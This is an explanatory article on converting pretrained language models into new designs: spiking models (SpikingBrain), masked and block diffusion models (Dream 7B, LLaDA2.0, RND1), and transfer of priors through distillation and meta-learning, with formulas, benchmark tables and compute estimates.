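In September 2025, a group led by Li Guoqi and Xu Bo at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a pair of language models that can pass signals between layers as spikes, the brief pulses with which neurons communicate. SpikingBrain2.0 followed in April 2026. In *Chinese Researchers Create Brain-Inspired AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*, a report for the news service Yicai, Dou (2025) described the first version as a "non-transformer path". But the models are converted transformers, much like those made by Priming. The spikes affect how they run, not how they learn, so SpikingBrain is further from starting a brain-like learning algorithm from a language model than its name suggests.

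In a July 2026 profile for China Science Daily, *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* ("A young team's unconventional exploration"), Zhao Guangli reports that Li wants to go further and replace the simple units of today's networks with ones that have rich dynamics of their own, as neurons do. Yuqi Pan, a doctoral student who helped design the models, told Zhao that the group most often discusses what AI designers can learn from a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The group therefore draws on evolution to design models that get their knowledge from Qwen.

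### How a number becomes a spike

A neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The usual simplified model is

vₜ₊₁ = λvₜ − θsₜ + xₜ₊₁, with sₜ = 1 if vₜ ≥ θ and 0 otherwise

Here v is the voltage, x the input and θ the threshold. The number λ is slightly below 1, so the voltage leaks away, and each spike lowers it by θ.

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, argue that this model suits large networks badly. The leak and the resets make training complex and unstable, and a fixed threshold leaves some neurons silent and others firing too much. They removed the leak and let the threshold follow the size of the signals. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations, the numbers that enter a layer for one token, then

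θ = (average size of the x's) / k, and sᵢ = xᵢ/θ, rounded to a whole number

The result sᵢ is a count of spikes, and k, normally 3, controls how readily the neurons fire. Suppose the activations are 0.2, −0.9, 0.1 and 2.8. Their average absolute value is 1, so with k = 3 the threshold is 1/3 and the counts are 1, −3, 0 and 8. Multiplying the counts by the threshold gives 0.33, −1, 0 and 2.67, which are close to the original activations.

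The last step spreads each count over several time steps. In the most compact scheme, each step stands for one binary digit. The count 8, or 1000 in binary, becomes a single spike in the fourth step, −3 becomes two negative spikes, and 0 stays silent. The layer's output is then

y = θ · Σₜ 2ᵗ⁻¹Wsₜ

where W holds the layer's weights. Every entry of sₜ is −1, 0 or 1, so a chip can add or subtract weights without multiplying, and it can skip the zeros. A neuromorphic chip, whose circuits stay idle until a spike arrives, could save energy this way.

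The spikes contain no information that the counts lack. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the integers and the spikes as "mathematically isomorphic". Rounding activations to small whole numbers is quantisation, a routine way to make models more efficient. The time steps are also virtual, because they all belong to one token and no voltage carries over to the next. So although Li set out to give the units richer dynamics, the units in these models have less internal dynamics than the textbook neuron above.

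### Conversion first, spikes afterwards

Both models in the first version started from Qwen2.5-7B. SpikingBrain-7B replaces full attention with linear attention in half of the layers and with attention limited to the last 4,096 tokens in the other half, so its memory use stops growing however long the text is. SpikingBrain-76B keeps full attention in four of its 28 layers, alongside linear attention. To make it larger, the group copied most of the feed-forward networks many times and added a component that chooses which copies process each token. The copies start out identical but become different during training. The model uses about 12 billion weights for each token.

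The conversion used about 150 billion tokens, with texts of 8,000 tokens at first and up to 128,000 later. Pan and colleagues describe this as about 2% of the 10 trillion tokens they say training from scratch would need. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so the conversion actually used less than 1% as much data. By the usual rule, converting the 7-billion-weight model took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly the same as for Priming's conversion of a model of similar size.

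All of this training used ordinary activations rather than spikes, as did the main benchmark tests. The group added the spikes afterwards by tuning the rounding on 128 samples of text, which took about an hour and a half on one chip. Adding the spikes and rounding the weights to eight bits together lowered the average score on seven tests from 70.0 to 68.8 for the smaller model and from 73.0 to 71.3 for the larger.

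Pan and colleagues note that the method also works during training, but this wouldn't amount to a new way of learning. A small change in an activation usually leaves its rounded count the same, so gradient descent gets no signal through the rounding. They use the standard solution of calculating the corrections as if the rounding were not there. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingMamba*, did train a spiking student, by distillation from a pretrained Mamba model. It scored 4.8% below its teacher, and reinforcement learning cut the gap to 2.2%. But distillation changes the student's training target, and training the student to match that target still requires a learning rule.

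### A tenth of the data

SpikingBrain2.0 has 5 billion weights and started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Of its 36 layers, 26 use a form of linear attention that divides the state into partitions and updates only some of them for each token. They also use a small window of recent tokens. Nine other layers store every key and value but read only the blocks that best match the query. The last layer keeps full attention.

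The group first trained the new model on 3 billion tokens by distillation from Qwen3, then on 11 billion tokens that included naturally long documents. The total of 14 billion is less than a tenth of the first version's. The group then used a million examples to train the model to follow instructions and reason step by step. All of this training took 4,656 chip-hours, or about six days on 32 Nvidia A100 chips, and more than a third of that time went to the last stage.

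The first stage gives unusually clear evidence of what the old weights contribute. Immediately after the change of architecture, the model's loss was above 10. Random guessing among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give about 12, so the converted model could barely predict text. After training on 3 billion tokens, it scored 69.9 on MMLU, compared with 72.5 for the original Qwen3. A new model of this size could not learn the subjects in that exam from so little text, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights and become usable again once the new layers fitted the old ones. The training data probably didn't supply it, because the unmodified Qwen3's score fell to 71.8 after training on half as much of the same data.

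### Speed and energy

The group trained the first version on a cluster of 512 chips, according to Zhao, from the Shanghai company MetaX. The run lasted more than two weeks without interruption and used 23.4% of the chips' theoretical capacity, compared with 25.8% for the same set-up on Nvidia's A800. This shows that a conversion of this size does not require Nvidia's chips, though the group used them for the second version.

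With an input of a million tokens, SpikingBrain-7B began its answer after 1.05 seconds on 32 Nvidia chips, compared with 27.9 seconds for Qwen2.5. The widely repeated hundredfold speedup is for 4 million tokens. The group could not run Qwen2.5 at that length, so it extrapolated the time from shorter texts. The speedup is much smaller for shorter inputs. On a single MetaX chip, the converted model handled 128,000 tokens in 12 seconds instead of 45, and 32,000 in 4.4 instead of 6.4. SpikingBrain2.0 began its answer about ten times as fast as Qwen3 at 4 million tokens, and both times were measured. But at 128,000 tokens, it took 9 milliseconds to write each further token, compared with 6 for Qwen3.

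This speed comes from the attention layers, as in other conversions, and not from spikes. Graphics chips work in lockstep and process the spike counts as ordinary integers, so the group reports the same times with and without spikes.

Spikes are supposed to save energy, but the evidence here is still theoretical. Pan and colleagues estimated that an average activation in the first version produces 1.13 spikes, each requiring one addition that uses 0.03 picojoules. The total is 0.034 picojoules, 85% less than an ordinary eight-bit multiplication and addition. They acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the control circuits and assumes that a chip can avoid fetching weights it doesn't need. Their figure of 69% sparsity is also less helpful than it sounds, because it counts empty time steps. The chip could skip the fetch entirely only for the 18% of activations that produce no spikes at all.

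The group designed a circuit for the second version, and in simulation it drew 317 milliwatts, 47% less than the 593 milliwatts of an eight-bit circuit. Even this may overstate the energy saving, because the figures are for power, not energy per calculation, and the spiking circuit takes in each number one binary digit at a time.

### Scores beside the source models

SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8 on MMLU, against 74.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. When the score expected from guessing is subtracted from both, it kept 83% of Qwen2.5-7B's score, about the same as Llamba and less than RADLADS. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese-language exams, it fell from 81.6 to 69.8. The larger model came closer, with 73.6 on MMLU against 75.3, but it scored below Qwen2.5-7B on all five tests despite having ten times as many weights. Both models did much worse than Qwen2.5 on a test of following instructions, scoring 42.7 and 49.7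 against 73.2.

By the same measure, SpikingBrain2.0 kept 93% of its source's MMLU score. Pan and colleagues report that it recovers more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's performance on average, but that figure compares it with the base version of Qwen3-4B. The conversion started from the instruction-tuned version, which averages 74.1 on the same eight tests. SpikingBrain2.0 averages 66.3, or 89% of that. Part of the difference is instruction training that wore off during the conversion, so a fairer comparison is with SpikingBrain2.0 after it had instruction training of its own:

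| Test | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SpikingBrain2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.2 | 81.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.0 | 68.8 |
| LongBench (understanding long texts) | 40.0 | 37.0 |

The conversion preserved factual knowledge best and lost much more ability in mathematics and programming. The gap is widest in competition mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, the reasoning version of SpikingBrain2.0 scored 23.3 and Alibaba's reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 73.3. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of hard problems in their training data. Another reason is that the conversion didn't start from Alibaba's reasoning model, so it couldn't inherit that model's training. When the group had SpikingBrain2.0 write its own solutions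 and trained it towards the probabilities of Alibaba's reasoning model, its score rose to 43.3 after about 18,000 samples.

### What is brain-like about it

SpikingBrain's sparse signals do resemble brain activity, at least on a chip that can exploit them, since most neurons in a brain are inactive at any moment. Its fixed-size memory is also brain-like, because linear attention layers, like people, don't keep a transcript of everything they have read. Pan and colleagues also liken the larger model's copied networks to specialised regions of the brain, but many ordinary language models have the same feature.

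Of these features, the fixed-size memory also hurt performance the most. On RULER with texts of 32,000 tokens, SpikingBrain-7B, whose memory is entirely fixed in size, scored 17.2. SpikingBrain2.0 scored 50.9, and the model it was built from scored 85.6. Training on better long documents probably explains some of the improvement between versions, but SpikingBrain2.0 also stores every key and value in ten of its layers, which makes its memory less like a brain's than the first version's.

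Neither version learns the way a brain does. The weights came from gradient descent on text, first at Alibaba and then during the conversion, and they stay fixed when the model is in use, whereas a person keeps learning from daily experience. The second version's linear layers do use the Gated DeltaNet update, but as in other converted models, what they learn that way lasts only for a single text.

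### How far knowledge carries

Pan and colleagues ran an experiment that helps show how much a new design can differ from the pretrained model's. They converted Qwen3-1.7B in three ways, each with the same 5 billion tokens of training, and measured how much of the original MMLU score each version recovered.

| Attention layers | MMLU | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention (the original) | 61.8 | 100% |
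| All limited to the last 4,096 tokens | 61.7 | about 100% |
| Half limited, half linear | 56.1 | 85% |
| All linear | 39.9 | 40% |

The more the new layers differed from the old ones, the less knowledge the same amount of training recovered. Longer training might close the gap, but a developer with a less familiar design should expect the transfer to need more of it. Spikes fit this pattern because they approximate the model's existing numbers, which makes them a small change to the design and keeps the loss of accuracy small.

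A new learning rule might be easier to combine with old weights in one respect, because it could change how the weights are updated without changing the network's calculations. But it might damage what the network had learned through gradient descent. SpikingBrain provides no evidence either way, since both versions used gradient descent throughout.

The 150 billion and 14 billion training tokens went mostly into recovering abilities that Qwen already had, so these small totals don't show that the converted models learn efficiently. To measure learning efficiency, someone would have to teach SpikingBrain2.0 and Qwen3 a subject that neither knows, using the same examples, and count how many each needs. Both models use the same learning rule, so there is little reason to expect SpikingBrain2.0 to need far fewer.

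## Dream and LLaDA2.0: the same weights put to a different training objective

Priming and SpikingBrain changed a transformer's layers but still trained it to predict the next token. Dream and LLaDA2.0 kept the layers and changed the objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce, so that the converted models restore missing words in any order. Gradient descent still adjusts the weights, but changing the objective is closer to a new learning algorithm than changing the architecture is. Some experiments also suggest that models learn more from limited data with the new objective. These conversions are therefore the nearest available test of whether a more data-efficient method can inherit knowledge and stay efficient.

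### Two exercises from one text

For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, an ordinary language model learns by reducing

L = −Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so a single pass trains the model at every position.

In masked diffusion, the training program picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random and replaces each token with a blank with probability t. The model sees the whole damaged text, including the words after each blank, and learns by reducing

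L = −(1/t) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | all visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the blanks. Suppose t is 0.5 and "the cat sat on the mat" becomes "the _ sat _ the _". If the model gives the missing words probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, their negative logarithms add up to 2.75, and dividing by t gives 5.5. The division compensates for the smaller number of predictions when t is low.

To generate text, the model starts with a row of blanks and repeatedly fills in some of them, often those where its predictions have the highest probability. It can fill several at once, which may make it faster than a model that generates one token at a time.

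The blanks also change each time the model sees the same text. Six tokens allow 2⁶, or 64, patterns of blanks, while in next-token prediction the model makes the same six predictions every time. This variety is the main proposed reason diffusion models learn more from repeated data.

### What the change breaks

A next-token model has never used later tokens when processing a given token. When engineers let it attend in both directions, every layer also averages over later tokens, so the layers above receive unfamiliar inputs. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) converted a Llama model with a billion weights, and its loss started high for this reason. The loss still stayed below that of a model starting from random weights throughout 200 billion tokens of training.

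A next-token model's predictions are also one position too early for standard diffusion training. Given "the cat sat", its output at "cat" is a prediction of "sat", whereas a standard diffusion model predicts a missing word at the blank itself. The shift operation keeps each position predicting the following token, so the prediction for a blank comes from the position before it.

In *Unifusion*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well this old output already performs the new task. They converted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a kind of diffusion that replaces words with random ones instead of blanks. Treating the shifted output as a guess at the original word gave a 48.6% lower average loss over the first 2,000 updates than treating it as another quantity that a diffusion model can predict, but the second approach caught up after about 10,000. They also opened attention gradually,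 so that training began from the pattern GPT-2 was pretrained with.

The blank never appears in ordinary pretraining, so the vector that represents it can shrink to almost zero, which makes the first updates dangerously large. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to this vector during those updates, because replacing it might have damaged other weights.

### Dream 7B

Ye and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and Huawei, started Dream 7B from Qwen2.5-7B. They kept its architecture, made its attention bidirectional and used the shift. They trained it on 580 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code, giving more weight to blanks with visible words nearby. That is about 3% of the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, compared with less than half a percent for Priming. But they didn't look for the smallest budget that would work, so the difference doesn't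 show how much harder it is to change the objective.

The obvious comparison is with LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that Shen Nie and colleagues trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B (source) | Dream 7B (converted) | LLaDA 8B (from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 71.9 | 69.5 | 65.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.0 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
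| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 70.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 41.1 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.7 | 57.9 | 32.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 63.6 | 56.2 | 39.0 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 6.2 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Sudoku | 21.0 | 81.0 | 46.0 |

Dream 7B kept 95% of its source model's MMLU margin over random guessing, and it beat LLaDA on every test in the table with a quarter of the diffusion training. The two projects used different data and loss weights, so the inherited weights may not account for all of Dream's lead. The Llama experiment is a cleaner comparison, and it also suggests that inherited weights help.

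Dream 7B's puzzle scores are unusual among the conversions so far because they are clearly higher than those of Qwen2.5, the model it started from. LLaDA also beat Qwen2.5 on both puzzles without inheriting anything, so the new objective probably accounts for much of the gain. In Sudoku, for example, it helps to be able to fill in the easy squares first. Dream 7B did much better than LLaDA, which suggests that the inherited knowledge and the new objective complement each other. The puzzles were tiny, though, on four-by-four grids.

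Dream 7B was somewhat behind Qwen2.5 on most ordinary tasks. After both models had instruction training, the gap was much larger in mathematics and programming, where Dream 7B scored 39.2 on MATH and 55.5 on HumanEval, against 75.5 and 84.8 for Qwen2.5. Much of this gap probably reflects the later training, since Qwen2.5 also had reinforcement learning and Dream 7B had only light supervised fine-tuning.

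Ye and colleagues also warn that too high a learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, quickly destroys what the model learned from left-to-right text, while too low a rate makes it hard for the model to learn diffusion at all.

### LLaDA2.0 and the gradual route

Bie and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Ant Group, scaled the conversion up to 100 billion weights. They started from two of the company's own next-token models, Ling-mini-2.0 with 16 billion weights and Ling-flash-2.0 with 100 billion. They write that switching the objective abruptly often makes training unstable and severely damages the model's knowledge.

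Their solution uses block diffusion, which divides a text into blocks, writes the blocks from left to right and restores the words within each one by diffusion. The loss for one block is

L = −(1/t) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | all earlier blocks, visible tokens in this block)

With one token per block, the only token is the blank, and the model has to predict it from everything before it. That is next-token prediction, so an ordinary language model is already a block diffusion model with blocks of size one. Bie and colleagues could therefore change the objective by changing the block size:

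1. They raised it from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, at which point the whole text was one block. They trained on a moderate amount of data at each size.
2. They did most of the training at 4,096. This is cheaper per token, because the program no longer has to process a clean copy of the earlier blocks alongside the damaged text.
3. They reduced the size again in steps, down to 32. Small blocks let the model store its work on finished text and write answers of any length.

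LLaDA2.0 also blocked attention between unrelated documents packed into the same training example. In its tests, this mattered more than the loss weighting used for Dream 7B.

After instruction training, they compared the models with their Ling counterparts on 47 tests, some of which appear here.

| Test | Ling-mini | LLaDA2.0-mini | Ling-flash | LLaDA2.0-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 47 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
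| MMLU | 82.2 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.8 | 48.0 | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 47.7 | 36.7 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| HumanEval | 86.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 94.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 79.9 | 64.2 | 87.6 | 82.3 |
| BFCL v3 (using software tools) | 54.0 | 70.9 | 67.6 | 75.4 |

The larger model kept almost all of its source model's MMLU score, and its average was close to the 73.6 of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. With extra training to make it more confident, it wrote 535 tokens a second, about twice as fast as the ordinary models. It is harder to say whether the new objective made it more capable, because Bie and colleagues converted the base models and then gave them their own instruction training, which may explain the gains in programming and tool use. A control like Priming's, with the same further training but no conversion, would have separated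 the effect of the objective from that of the training.

Both LLaDA2.0 models did worse than their source models on ZebraLogic, which, like Sudoku, tests whether a model can satisfy many constraints at once. This is also a reason to be careful about Dream 7B's success at Sudoku. The final block size may explain the lower scores. A model that works in blocks of 32 tokens still writes mostly from left to right, so the largest of these conversions generates text in a way fairly similar to its source model.

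A controlled comparison in *Efficient-DLM* (2025) also favours staying close to the original model. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained further on 50 billion tokens, block-wise attention gave 8.94% higher average accuracy than fully two-way attention and kept the weights closer to their original values. Giving the model uncorrupted earlier blocks and removing the shift raised the advantage to 19.12%. The shift therefore isn't essential, though it helped preserve Dream 7B's knowledge.

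### Limiting what changes

Radical Numerics' *RND1* is a diffusion model with 30 billion weights, converted from Qwen3-30B-A3B by training on 500 billion tokens. Its developers switched the model to bidirectional attention in a single step. According to Bie and colleagues, the developers found that the model lost knowledge unless they kept the changes to its dense layers small.

Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, went further: in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, they froze the feed-forward networks and the table that turns tokens into vectors, and trained the rest. Training ran up to twice as fast, and the model did slightly better at programming. Goldstein and colleagues had guessed, when converting transformers to RWKV, that these parts store most of a model's knowledge.

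Peng and colleagues combined this with a second way of preserving knowledge. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean text from left to right while the student reads the damaged version, and the student learns by reducing

L = L(diffusion) + λ · average of (1 − cos(h, h′))

Here h is the vector that one of the student's layers produces for a token, and h′ is the original model's vector for the same token at the same layer. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The training therefore pushes the student to represent the text as the original model did while it learns to restore missing words.

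After 200,000 updates, the model with 0.6 billion weights solved 31.0% of HumanEval problems in at least one of ten attempts with alignment, and 24.9% without it. With 1.7 billion weights, alignment raised the share from 31.1% to 40.5%. The gain depended heavily on how strictly the student had to match the original. In the smaller model, matching the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions gave 25.0%, almost the same as no alignment. With cosine matching, a λ of 10 gave the 31.0%, while 1 gave 22.6% and 20 gave 29.3%. Priming's layers also did worse when they had to copy the originals too closely.

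These models are still weak at programming. The largest, with 4 billion weights, solved 30.5% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 56.7% for Dream 7B. Within ten attempts, it solved 61.6%, slightly more than Dream 7B's 59.2%.

A converted model can also take on some later improvements to the model it was converted from. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes taking the weight changes from a next-token model's post-training, the stage that teaches it to follow instructions and reason, and adding them directly to a diffusion model. This works for post-training, but weight changes from further pretraining do not transfer well. A developer could apparently copy new behaviors this way, but would have to teach the diffusion model a large body of new knowledge separately.

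### Do diffusion models learn more from the same data?

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a hundred next-token models and a hundred diffusion models on small datasets that they repeated many times. With 100 million tokens of text, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes and then got worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving.

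They summarise the value of repetition with a formula from earlier work on next-token models:

D′ = U + U · R · (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

U is the number of unique tokens in the dataset, E is the number of passes over it, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would be worth as much as those passes. A larger R means that repeated data loses its value more slowly. The estimates of R are about 31 for next-token models and 500 for diffusion models. With those values, 100 passes over a dataset are worth about as much as 31 fresh datasets of the same size for a next-token model, and 91 for a diffusion model.

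Ni, Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage in larger models in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). A diffusion model with a billion weights learned about as much from 0.5 billion unique tokens as a next-token model did from 1.5 billion. They also trained one model of each kind, both with 1.7 billion weights, on 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code repeated about 150 times, and the diffusion model ended up better at programming.

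But Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion needs over a hundred times as much training compute as next-token prediction to reach its full potential. Prabhudesai and colleagues calculate that the compute at which diffusion overtakes next-token prediction grows as the number of unique tokens to the power 2.174, so ten times the data requires about 150 times the compute. Their formula is unreliable for datasets much larger than the small ones they studied. For 10 billion tokens it gives about 10²⁴ FLOP, but diffusion overtook during Ni's Python run, which used only about 1.5 × 10²² in total. Both groups agree that next-token prediction is better when fresh data is plentiful and compute is limited. Diffusion resembles a person in learning from little data, but not in the computation it needs, since Cotra estimates that a person uses only about as much as pretraining an 8-billion-weight model.

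The advantage may not come from diffusion itself. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. They separated the effect of the damaged input from that of the diffusion objective, and tried two standard ways of discouraging a model from memorising its data.

| Training method | Average of six tests |
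|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 46.8 |
| Next-token prediction with random blanks in the input | 48.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Next-token prediction with stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small | 50.0 |
| Next-token prediction with dropout, which switches off random units | 51.3 |

Blanks in the input account for nearly all of diffusion's gain in this experiment, and dropout did better still. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) extends the idea by removing mainly the tokens that a next-token model can easily predict and therefore memorise. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Chen from the one behind DASH) also found that varying the training task helps. A small next-token model trained on 75 million tokens stopped improving after 16 passes, at a loss of 4.015.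 The loss reached 3.805 when some words were replaced at random, some texts were reversed and the model had to predict some tokens further ahead.

The other side tested similar remedies and got different results. Ni and colleagues found that blanks and dropout helped next-token models but left them well behind diffusion, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from blanks or from dropout in the attention layers. Prabhudesai's group did bring a next-token model close to diffusion by training it on the same text in 16 different orders. Gao and colleagues gave the extra protection against memorising only to next-token models, and they stopped after 120 passes, when diffusion may have had more to gain from further training. Varied training tasks clearly help a model to reuse data, but it is less clear that a model needs diffusion to get them.

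### Whether the advantage survives conversion

These comparisons showed efficient learning in models that all started from random weights. Dream 7B and LLaDA2.0 inherited pretrained weights, but their evaluations measured what the models could do, not how many examples they needed to learn something new.

Peng and colleagues ran their aligned conversion on a random sample of 0.8 billion tokens from their 50-billion-token training set, with the same number of updates as the run that drew on the full set. If they used the usual 200,000 updates, the model saw each example about 17 times. It did better at programming than the full-set model. A converted model can therefore tolerate a lot of repeated data, at least while it is learning to restore missing words.

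This doesn't show that the student learns efficiently. The original Qwen3 could already program, so the training may mostly have taught the student to use that ability in a new way. Peng and colleagues also didn't train a next-token model on the same repeated sample. It might have kept improving for 17 passes too, since the next-token model in Chen's experiment kept improving for 16 passes.

There is good reason to expect the advantage to survive, because it comes from the variety of the exercises, which the training program can set for any starting weights. But the methods that preserve old knowledge might interfere with it. Low learning rates, frozen layers and alignment all keep the student close to its source, so it may be slow to learn material the source hadn't learned. A developer might have to keep these restrictions during the conversion and loosen them afterwards, when the student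 could forget some of the old knowledge.

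## Passing on priors through a teacher's outputs and synthetic data

The conversions described so far all began by copying an old model's weights. If those weights don't fit a new design, developers can use distillation or a synthetic curriculum instead. These methods seem to save much less computation than copying weights does, and researchers disagree about how well they pass on priors.

### How the student's loss depends on the teacher's

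Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how well distillation works across model sizes. They trained transformers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, on text the teachers had not trained on. In some runs they fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and number of training tokens, and in others they fixed the student and varied the teacher.

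For ordinary training, a standard formula predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and training tokens D:

L₀ = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student's loss follows a longer formula:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

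Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N and D describe the student, and L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, even for models stronger than those used to fit it. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T, so a small teacher that trained for a long time is as good as a large one with the same loss.

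Everything after the first L_T is the student's shortfall, the amount by which its loss exceeds the teacher's. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows and sees more tokens, so with unlimited size and data the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The square bracket depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student, and it is close to 1 when the teacher is much stronger. The factor before it then makes the shortfall grow as the teacher improves. Past a certain point, a better teacher therefore produces a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. In a simplified mathematical model, Busbridge and colleagues traced it to teachers that spread a limited budget over patterns the student can't represent, leaving less for the patterns it can.

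### Who pays for the teacher

By the usual approximation, distilling one student takes

6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T FLOP

where S marks the student and T the teacher. The three terms are the cost of training the student, of running the teacher on the student's text, and of training the teacher. Suppose a student with a billion weights learns from 20 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion weights and trained on 200 billion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and running the teacher takes 4 × 10²⁰, but training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10²², a hundred times as much as training the student.

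Busbridge and colleagues used a more exact count to work out the best use of a given compute budget. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training on text always does at least as well as distillation. If the teacher already exists, or will also serve customers or teach many other students, distillation does better up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well.

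The savings below the threshold are moderate. In one example, a student with 500 million weights reached a loss of 2.4 with about three-quarters of the compute and two-thirds of the tokens that ordinary training needed. A student with 10 billion weights reached 2.2 with about half of each. (The paper attaches these figures to the case in which the developer also trains the teacher. That contradicts its main result, so they probably belong to a case with an existing teacher.)

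Priming, by contrast, needed less than 1% of the pretraining compute. The comparison is loose, because Priming's students were the same size as their source models and its developers measured success by test scores. But it suggests that a developer who can't use the old weights loses most of the compute savings.

All of the students in these experiments used the same learning algorithm as their teachers. If a student needed far less text, running the teacher would take less compute, since that compute grows with the number of tokens the student sees. But the student would also reach the teacher's level sooner, and from then on the teacher's probabilities would limit how much it improved. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and then switching to ordinary training, which would probably suit an efficient learner even better. They expect their broader findings to apply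 to students that learn from text a teacher has written, but they didn't test this.

### Invented languages

Distillation passes on whatever the teacher's predictions contain, useful or not. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to pass on only one chosen bias.

The idea for the bias came from a program by Yang and Piantadosi that learns artificial languages. The program is Bayesian. It gives each possible rule a prior probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the rule fits the examples. For instance, the strings a, aa and aaa fit both a rule that allows any number of a's and a rule that allows only one, two or three. The program chooses the first because its prior favours rules with short descriptions. It can learn many patterns from ten or fewer examples, but it can take up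 to seven days to learn a single language, and it can't handle a realistic amount of English.

McCoy and Griffiths wanted a neural network with a similar bias and none of these limits. They wrote a generator that builds random languages from a few basic operations, such as joining symbols, choosing between them and repeating them. One such language has an A, then one or more Cs, then either F or B, which allows ACF and ACCB. The generator produces languages with short descriptions more often. They sampled 25,000 languages from it and did the following for each:

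1. They copied the network and trained the copy on between 10 and 200 strings from the language.
2. They tested the copy on 1,000 strings from the same language.
3. They adjusted the original network's weights in the direction that would have made the trained copy do better on the test.

In its basic form, the adjustment is

Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ − γ∇L(M′ᵢ)

where M stands for the original weights, M′ for the copy's weights after training, L for the copy's loss on the test and γ for the size of the step. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which a change to the original weights would raise that loss fastest. The procedure, known as meta-learning, doesn't teach the network any one language. It looks for starting weights from which the network can learn a new language quickly.

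The researchers then tried the network on 56 new languages. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian program and at most five minutes per language. An identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples. But the researchers had done much of the search in advance, as evolution does, using roughly 2.6 million training strings and 25 million test strings, so the network needed a lot of data overall.

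On English, the benefit was much smaller. After training on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children, the prepared network had a perplexity of 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of less than half a percent. The preparation helped more when data was scarce. In an earlier version of the work, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported that a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text had a perplexity of 51.2 with the preparation and 57.4 without it, an 11% improvement and the largest among the sizes they tried.

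McCoy and Griffiths also removed some operations from the generator to see whether the network's bias changed accordingly. Without repetition, the network became worse at new artificial languages that involve repetition, as they had predicted. The effects on English were less predictable. For example, removing a different operation, which keeps separate parts of a string in step, also hurt the network's handling of repeated structures in English. They concluded that the method reliably passes on the intended bias for tasks like those used to prepare the network, and less predictably for others.

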